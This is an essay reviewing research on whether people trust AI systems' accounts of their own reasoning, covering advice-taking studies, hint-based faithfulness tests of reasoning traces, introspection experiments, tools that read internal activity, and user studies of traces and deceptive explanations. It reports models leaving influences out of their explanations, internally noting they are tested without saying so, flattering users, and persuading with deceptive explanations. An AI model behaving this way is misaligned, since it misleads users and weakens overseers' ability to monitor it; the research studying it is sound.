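Participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 on average and its capacity for experience at 12, and 43% gave its consciousness the lowest possible rating. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice considerably more often, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher took its advice slightly less often. Consciousness ratings had a weak negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship.

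Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts. They add that this might not hold for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem useful.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take its advice more often. A researcher who had used only a questionnaire would have concluded that people who see a chatbot as more conscious also rely on it more.

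This is good evidence against the claim that belief in a machine mind drives reliance, but much weaker evidence that people discount what machines tell them. When ChatGPT's choice conflicted with theirs, participants switched to it 58% of the time. The advice was right 62% of the time and their own first answers 63% of the time, so switching left them no more accurate. However, they believed the advice came from ChatGPT and might reasonably have expected it to know more than they did about facts like the population of Colombia, so their refusal to switch in 42% of conflicts could look stubborn. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether the name "ChatGPT" made people more or less willing to switch.

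The results are also weak evidence against the idea that people discount what chatbots say as they become more familiar with them. Frequent chatbot users took ChatGPT's advice about as readily as infrequent users and attributed about as much consciousness to it. But this comparison is between different people at one point in time, and frequent users may have liked chatbots more from the start. Beliefs about machine minds can also change. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) links these beliefs to how other people describe the technology, and suggests that such descriptions may also change how people rely on a model's answers.

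### Resistance to machine advice

People sometimes reject a machine's advice when they would do better to take it. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* summarises earlier research showing that fixed rules for turning information into a judgement tend to be more accurate than individual experts. Many people prefer the expert anyway. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

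Algorithm aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. Whether events match people's expectations may also matter. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments in which AI suggestions contradicted people's own judgement. When events matched their expectations, people tended to dismiss these suggestions, often because they assumed the AI was malfunctioning. They were less dismissive after something had surprised them.

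Labels can also change how people react to the same kind of text. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI-generated text created more closeness than text from people, but only when it was labelled as human-written. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, an experiment on feedback in higher education, people rated a chatbot as less benevolent than a human. Both results fit the discounting view, although feeling close to a writer or thinking that the writer means well is quite different from believing an account of how an answer was produced.

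Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) come closer to that question in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where they gave people "bogus explanations" that were plausible but completely unfaithful. Eighty people heard short clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their guesses.

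ABBA-cadabra did not exist, and the researchers set its predictions so that half were right. For 40 of the participants, they added explanations from ChatGPT. They picked a line of each song at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. In one explanation, ChatGPT said that a German line about having thought it was far too late showed determination and perseverance.

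Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations changed at least one guess to match the AI, against ten of the 40 who saw none. That difference could easily be chance, and the average rate of switching was 8% in both groups. The group with explanations also had less reason to switch, because they had guessed better before seeing anything from the AI (70% right against 63%). The experiment therefore doesn't show that bogus explanations make people suspicious, though it gives some evidence that they don't persuade people who have already made up their minds.

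Participants' comments about ABBA-cadabra were more favourable than their behaviour suggested. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, but those who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 for those who had not, on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 23 who commented on how plausible the explanations were, two called them implausible, and five thought they sounded plausible but that the AI had too little information to predict well. Nobody mentioned noticing that some explanations praised a singer's delivery, which the system could not have heard because it had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

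### A mind, advice and an account

Denying that a machine has a mind, distrusting its advice and disbelieving what it says about itself are three different things. A driver can be certain that a satnav has no mind and ignore the route it suggests, yet still believe it when it says it is recalculating. People believe many such self-reports, including a phone's estimate of its remaining battery. They may do so precisely because they think a machine has no feelings to hide and nothing to gain by lying.

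Some experiments suggest that believing a message comes from a machine can make people more open to it. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four studies with 2,061 people who read messages opposing their views. Participants judged AI sources to be less biased than human ones and less intent on persuading them, and were more receptive to their messages.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a different cause of the same result. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, participants talked to an AI instructed to change their minds. It presented itself to some as a person and to others as an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't expect to change a machine's, so they don't bother to argue. As a result, they aren't reminded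 of their reasons for what they already think. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, and the advantage of presenting itself as an AI shrank. It also lost that advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

According to the discounting view, people believe that an assistant is a fixed mechanism. If Tomaino is right, that belief can make them easier to persuade.

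Knowing that a response comes from an AI may also fail to protect people from flattery, even if they resist a machine that contradicts them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a single conversation with an assistant that took people's side in a personal conflict left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for whether people thought the response came from an AI.

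The evidence so far concerns minds and advice. The best evidence here on whether people believe a machine's self-descriptions is a small detail in the Eurovision study. Spillner and colleagues asked people who had seen the bogus explanations what they thought the AI's answers were based on. Twelve mentioned the content of the lyrics, which proves little because the researchers had told everyone that the AI used lyrics. But one person mentioned the melody and another the instruments. The explanations suggested that the AI could hear music, and nothing in the researchers' description of it did, so these two people probably believed the explanations, whether or not they followed the predictions. Two people are too few to show how common this is.

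The ratings that Colombatto and colleagues collected suggest that discounting might also depend on what an assistant says about itself. Most people are fairly willing to attribute reasoning and memory to ChatGPT, but they are mostly unwilling to attribute guilt to it. They could easily accept a description of its reasoning, such as "I compared the two populations," and still dismiss an expression of remorse, such as "I feel terrible about that mistake." Colombatto and colleagues didn't test this, since the advice in their study came with no explanation.

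### Useful statements that go unheard

If people discount what an assistant says about itself, adding such an explanation to an answer should change little. Users would accept about as many answers with an explanation as without, and they would give the same explanation less weight from an assistant than from a colleague. They would also disbelieve some explanations that are accurate.

If people discount what machines say about themselves, they are more likely to ignore a useful self-description than to trust a false one. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to total a company's sales for the year from two files. The assistant can't open the second file and says that its total covers only January to June. A manager who has learned to skip such remarks will report half a year's sales as a full year's. Users with the same habit would also miss an honest warning that an answer is a guess. Even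 if developers made assistants much more candid about their limits, users who ignored these remarks would not benefit.

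## The view that the accounts are accurate enough to deserve some trust

Users over-trust an assistant's account of itself only if it is less accurate than they think. Some researchers argue that these accounts, though incomplete and sometimes badly wrong, are accurate enough to be useful. They expect people who read the accounts to understand the assistant better than people who skip them.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

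The best evidence for this view comes from the prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model reads a short description, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, answers a yes-or-no question about it, and explains the answer. The researchers then pick a second description from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two details. A second model sees both descriptions and the first answer, and guesses the original model's answer for the second description, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation correctly names age as the deciding factor, it should help the second model guess correctly when the second patient is twenty years younger.

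The researchers ran this test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions about illness, income, employees who might quit, a bank's marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results into two measures:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

share of possible improvement = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

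The second measure divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can't improve by more than 10 points. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and about 82% with it. They gained roughly 9.5 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The smallest Qwen model gave the weakest explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, bigger models did not explain themselves better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, had the highest score, and letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no measurable difference.

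These gains arose partly because the predictors, without an explanation, too often expected the second answer to differ from the first. When the model's answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a change 39% of the time, and explanations cut this to 20%. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often to begin with and gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. Explanations may therefore help less when a reader is already good at predicting the model. The predictors were all models, so these results don't show how much people would gain.

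Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who took its stated principle seriously would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

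Explanations also helped much more on some subjects than on others, delivering 43% of the possible improvement in predictions for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. For one Gemma model, predictions were worse with explanations of its moral choices than without them.

Even a perfect explanation will sometimes fail to predict a model's answer if the model answers the same question differently on different runs. To measure this effect for two of the models, the researchers considered a hypothetical predictor that always knew the model's most common answer. It would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement for one model and 91% for the other. The real explanations achieved about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall has a cause other than inconsistent answers.

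### Causes that an account leaves out

A prediction test measures how much an account reveals. To detect omissions, researchers plant a cause themselves and check whether the account mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues made this method well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their answers with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the pattern.

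Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the method to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another stated that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence, and a separate model judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged it.

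The two versions of the question differ only in the hint, and nothing about the subject favours the hinted option. A switch to that option is therefore good evidence that the hint caused it, though a few switches may be chance. If the trace gives only chemical reasons for the option, it has left out a cause. A trace that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences, so the method can't show that an account is complete.

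In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Young found a higher rate of 70% overall, with individual models ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek R1 was in both studies, and its rate in the second was 75%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement could account for the difference. To see how much the standard matters, compare two ways Young judged the same traces. One counted almost any mention of the hint as acknowledgement, and the other counted only traces that depended on the hint to reach their answer. For the Stanford professor hint, the first gave 97% and the second 54%.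 The traces nearly always mention the professor, so the gap comes from whether a mention is enough to count as admitting the professor's influence.

The kind of hint made as much difference as the model. The acknowledgment rate in the traces was 79% for hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 36% for those about an earlier answer. The second kind is closer to ordinary use, because people often mention what they or someone else already thinks, as the student with the chemistry question did, but seldom give an assistant a stolen answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 reported 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

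Even a trace that acknowledges the hint may be no use to someone who reads only the answer. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and found them in about 88% of the traces and 29% of the answers that followed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them only to select an answer, and a short answer has little room to mention the hint.

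When researchers ask for an explanation, it can be more informative than the trace. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' explanations helped predictors more than their traces did, perhaps because the traces were over five times as long.

A model's explanations can also omit realistic causes, such as a job candidate's sex. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' sexes, it preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never sex, so an employer who read them would have had no reason to suspect that sex had influenced the choice.

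GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. When the models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a badly misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex or race did not. The researchers conclude that these models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh complicated evidence, rather than covering up a social bias. But the explanations of moral choices were the least informative, and one of those choices, between four men and four women, depended on sex.

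The same researchers object that hint experiments will stop working as models learn to ignore hints, because there will be no influence left to acknowledge. Young's models still followed hints, switching to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of trials on average. A more serious objection is that hints are unlike most of what drives a model's answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points to a training method that improved results by 35 points on hint questions but by only 2 on ordinary ones.

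Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts, instead of planting hints, and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that picks a random number. It got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", but "max" was not the largest number the function could return. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They also ran the search on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the models' visible reasoning.

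### Whether models know why they answered

An explanation could help a predictor without coming from self-knowledge, because an outsider can often infer the reasoning behind an answer from the question and the answer alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped slightly more in all five model families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where their own explanations produced 35.9% of the possible improvement in prediction and other models' explanations produced 31.7%.

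The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. The Gemma models also showed the advantage, and they don't produce a separate reasoning trace, so it can't have come from rereading one. Still, the outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. A well-informed stranger could have guessed most of what the models' own explanations offered, just as people who only heard about Nisbett and Wilson's experiments guessed the same causes that participants reported. Such guesses are often right, but they are least likely to be right when a model answers for an unusual reason, which is when a user most needs the explanation.

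Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have special access to themselves. They trained two small models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. After training on the same records, another model predicted each model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The two results don't strictly conflict, since this one concerns yes-or-no predictions by small models after training and the other concerns explanations from a wider range of models. But any advantage there is in a model describing itself is small.

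Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have any such access. They argue that a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, with no information about how it produced that answer. An example from Anthropic fits this argument well. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total, while another calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

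The researchers traced these steps in a simplified stand-in for the model, so they may have missed some, but they found nothing that resembled carrying the 1. The model had learned one way to add and a different way to explain addition, which came from text in which people explain it. Its explanation would also have done well in a prediction test, because anyone who believed it would expect correct answers to similar sums and would usually get them. An account can therefore help people predict a model's behavior while being false about how the model works.

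*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, another 2025 paper from Anthropic, suggests that models have some access to their internal states. The researchers recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They added this activity to a model during an unrelated exchange and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported one when the researchers had added nothing.

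A second experiment in that research tested the model's claims about its intentions. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. If the researchers had also added the internal activity for "bread" beforehand, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Its claim about its intention therefore depended partly on its internal state, not only on the text it could read back. But the experiment also shows that such claims can easily be false, and it covered only a single word already in the reply. None of these experiments tested whether models keep promises about actions that may come many steps later, such as a promise to leave a file alone.

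### Reading the trace or the internal activity

One reason to expect some reasoning traces to be accurate is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps must contribute to the answer. Du and colleagues cite research that found reasoning tends to be faithful under this condition. They also cite research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

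In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers removed steps from the reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. These percentages don't measure honesty, because a step can be unnecessary and still describe the model's reasons correctly. But they suggest that o4-mini's reasoning trace is a better guide to how it solved a maths problem than to how it answered a medical question.

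The newest models may rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from older models could therefore make current reasoning traces look more complete than they are.

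If models do more of their work without writing it out, researchers need another way to examine it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to translate another model's internal activity, which is long lists of numbers, into ordinary text. They trained a second model to rebuild the numbers from the text alone, and both models were trained to bring the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on this research, such signs appeared on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark.

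Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for the general public, presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. In the more cautious technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training rewards explanations for allowing the model's internal numbers to be rebuilt, not directly for being faithful, and that the explanations can contain false claims. Each explanation is therefore another account that someone has to decide whether to believe.

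Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and two other tools that read internal activity. A predictor with access to them forecast a model's behaviour no better than one that saw only the conversation. The translations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one had caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The translations might still help with other questions, such as whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity was proving workable and that Anthropic already used such tools to monitor its models, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

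### How much trust the accounts deserve

A single accuracy figure is not enough to determine how much users should believe. Suppose a user assumes that 70% of traces would mention an influence like Young's hints. That is about right for the 12 models together, but far too high for Seed-1.6-Flash and too low for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. With any one model, the user would also have to expect traces to mention a stolen answer key more often than a professor's opinion, and explanations to be more useful for a diabetes prediction than for a moral choice. Most users have no way of knowing any of this, because a misleading explanation reads much like a good one.

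The evidence supports a modest version of this view. A model's explanation of an ordinary judgement usually helps at least a little in predicting what the model will do next. But it is poor evidence that nothing else influenced the answer, and, as the addition example shows, it may be wrong about how the model reached the answer even when it is useful.

### Where the three views disagree

The first two views make incompatible predictions about users. The third is about how accurate the accounts are, so it could be true alongside either of them. If the accounts are fairly accurate and people discount them, people trust them too little, but people who believe every account over-trust the inaccurate ones, however accurate the accounts are on average. The table shows what each view implies for four questions that experiments with people can address.

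| | People trust accounts as they would a person's | People discount accounts | Accounts deserve some trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an account help users tell right answers from wrong ones? | No, they accept more of both | No, it changes little | It can, if it exposes the model's real grounds |
| Do users believe accounts of reasoning and intentions? | Yes, whether or not they are faithful | Mostly not, even when they are faithful | They should believe some of them |
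| Do users give stated doubt the right weight? | They take it as they would a colleague's | They ignore it | They should, as far as it tracks mistakes |
| Do apologies earn more trust than they should? | Yes, even if nothing changes afterwards | No, they have little effect | Only if the same mistakes continue |

Even a perfectly faithful account might not help users catch a mistake. Only readers who knew the size of a Go board could spot the mistake in ChatGPT's rice calculation. Other readers would have seen a tidy series of steps, which might have made them more likely to accept the wrong answer.

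## Whether seeing the reasoning makes users better judges of the answer

A tidy but mistaken calculation can lead a reader to accept a wrong answer, or it can help an attentive reader reject it. Researchers have run several experiments to find out which happens more often. In most of them, researchers give people answers that are wrong about half the time and compare how well people do with and without some account of the reasoning. The results are more mixed than a reader of the abstracts would expect.

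### Hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem without one. They recruited high school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. Each person judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems, four answered correctly and four incorrectly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a fixed $3.

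There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the raw reasoning trace, and the third saw a short summary of it. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments for and against, using only the question and the answer.

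| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

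In their abstract, Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations, and only weakly, since acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw traces judged about 60 answers in 100 correctly, the same as people who saw both sides of the argument, compared with 53 for people who saw only the answer. The paper also describes the arguments for and against as the only addition that improved both acceptance rates, but summaries improved both too, by less.

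Nor is there enough evidence to conclude that traces help. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and could be off by nine or ten percentage points in either direction. The main text has no significance tests, and those in an appendix compare each group with the one that saw both sides, so none compares traces with the answer alone. In the two significant comparisons of how people judged the answers, people who saw only the answer were less accurate than people who saw both sides, and people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than people who saw both sides. Simpler comparisons in the same appendix don't rule out that either difference is zero.

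### Feeling helped

After each problem, participants who had seen an account said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

This is nearly the reverse of the order one would hope for. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing how R1 had solved the problem, and the screen introduced them with "This answer may be correct because", which doesn't describe how R1 reached the answer. The trace may be an unreliable guide to R1's working, but R1 did produce it on the way to the answer. Participants may have been answering an easier question, such as whether the text was clear. If so, they mistook a clear solution for an account of the model's reasoning, the same confusion that Kim and colleagues found in their interviews.

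People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace rated helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Trace rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When a trace made sense to participants, they accepted nearly every answer, including 43 of the 51 wrong ones, so feeling that they understood gave them very little protection against errors. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the trace hadn't helped. But the numbers are small and participants decided for themselves which traces made sense, so these results don't show that confusing people improves their judgement.

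### Summaries, full traces and self-assessment

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a larger experiment in which 559 people solved problems themselves with an AI's help. Each person worked through ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had to consult the AI in a chat window at least once per problem and could ask it anything else they liked. The AI was right on five of the ten problems. One group saw only its answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

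At the end, everyone guessed how many problems they had solved correctly. The researchers promised a small bonus for an accurate guess.

| Shown | Problems solved | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores, but neither did. Anyone who copied the AI's answers would have scored 5, and people who saw full traces scored less than half a point higher. They thought they had done as well as everyone else. In every group, people's estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores (the correlations were about 0.1 or lower).

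The low score for full traces is hard to interpret. GPT-5's raw trace isn't available, so that group used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two used GPT-5. The researchers picked problems on which the two models scored the same, but their reasoning and follow-up replies could still have differed in quality. The extra button may also have affected the score.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5, and closer to what users of the popular assistants see. Summaries made no detectable difference to scores, but they raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale and made the sessions more interesting and enjoyable. People who enjoyed the interaction more also overestimated their scores more, even after controlling for how much they trusted the AI. This is only a correlation, and people may enjoy themselves more because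 they think they are doing well.

Participants' comments show that people used the same text in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% described mostly taking the AI's answer, and 21% described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one participant called the responses "so incredibly long". Some of them asked the AI to shorten its reasoning, which gave them something like the summaries the other group read.

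### Whether the reader can check the steps

A reader who can't test any step of an explanation can judge it only by how convincing it sounds. The large experiment by Kim and colleagues compared the effects of explanations and of source links that people could open. The 308 participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Theta, a fictional assistant, gave an answer with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

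| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gap in the first row is negative because people tend to get these questions wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more likely than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and that difference was significant.

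These results suggest that what a machine adds to its answer can influence people, at least when it adds facts about the world rather than an account of its own workings. An explanation changed agreement with right answers by 11 points. It also reduced how often participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question, from 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones without an explanation or sources to about 28% of either kind with an explanation.

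Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened links may have been more careful people already, and they still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. All the links were real and relevant to the question, which users can't always expect. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no links.

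Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they knew how to solve it. On problems that people said they knew immediately, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those who also saw a reasoning trace. People who already have the solution need only compare it with the AI's, and more text may make that harder. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, those who saw only the answer were right 47% of the time, compared with 59% for those who also saw a trace. This counts against the view that reasoning helps only those who can check it. Readers may have relied on a cruder cue than the mathematics, such as how often the model doubled back, but the researchers didn't test this, and the groups are too small for the results to be strong evidence.

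Ordinary traces may just be badly laid out for checking. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a format meant to fix this. The model labels each part of its solution as, for example, a goal, a premise or an intermediate result, and writes every step so that a reader can check it without remembering the rest. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, or correct it and have the model redo everything after it.

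The format didn't make the models worse at maths. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.9% of a standard set of word problems with it and 95.3% with ordinary reasoning, and a much smaller model improved from 36.7% to 48.7%. Schröppel then asked 80 people to judge solutions to four of these problems, two right and two wrong, and to correct any errors they found. People who used the new format rated it 6.09 out of 7 for ease of use and 5.83 for usefulness, compared with 5.69 and 5.43 from those who used ordinary reasoning. Both differences were significant in one-sided tests. This is a benefit because people are less likely to check reasoning that is unpleasant to read.

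People who saw the new format did not judge the solutions more accurately. They were right about 62% of them, against 68% for people who saw ordinary reasoning. Only 13 of the 37 people in the new-format group recognised a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 in the other group. Among those who did, corrections led to the right answer 36% of the time with the new format and 60% with ordinary reasoning. The differences in judgement accuracy and correction success were not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to show whether the format helps, harms or makes no difference.

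Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the structured solutions were about three times as long. Most adults can check the arithmetic in these problems, so a lack of knowledge probably wasn't what stopped the participants. The experiment can't show whether either format is better than showing no reasoning, because everyone saw one or the other.

### Hearing one side or both

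Palod and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to explain why answers were correct, and it did so whether or not they were. The fact that a model can produce such an explanation is therefore no evidence that the answer is right. Readers can still learn something if the explanation is noticeably weak, but they have to judge that without seeing the arguments against the answer.

Adding the other side lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 58.0% to 46.9%, but it also lowered acceptance of right answers from 74.0% to 67.7%. More than half of the drop for wrong answers might therefore be plain caution, and only about five percentage points might come from users getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

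The case against an answer would also discourage people from accepting right answers, because the model writes it on request too. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against listed mistakes that somebody could have made, such as forgetting to halve a total, but didn't identify any in the solution. A reader who can't do calculus can't tell these hypothetical mistakes from a real objection.

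The MIT study *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the one-sided case is deliberately false. In it, 589 people rated how true 20 statements were, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Some people rated news headlines and others rated trivia. After each rating, an AI gave its own verdict, sometimes honestly and sometimes deceptively, and people could revise their rating. For some participants the AI only labelled the statement true or false, while for others it also explained why.

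Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than false labels alone did, and were more persuasive than honest explanations. One possible reason is that an honest explanation often confirms what a person already thinks, which leaves less belief to change. Another is that a deceptive explanation can be built mostly from true statements. Danry and colleagues imagine an assistant defending the claim that making vaccines is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It says that two manufacturing processes, lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography, release harmful gases. Manufacturers do use both processes, so a reader who looks up the terms will find that they are real.

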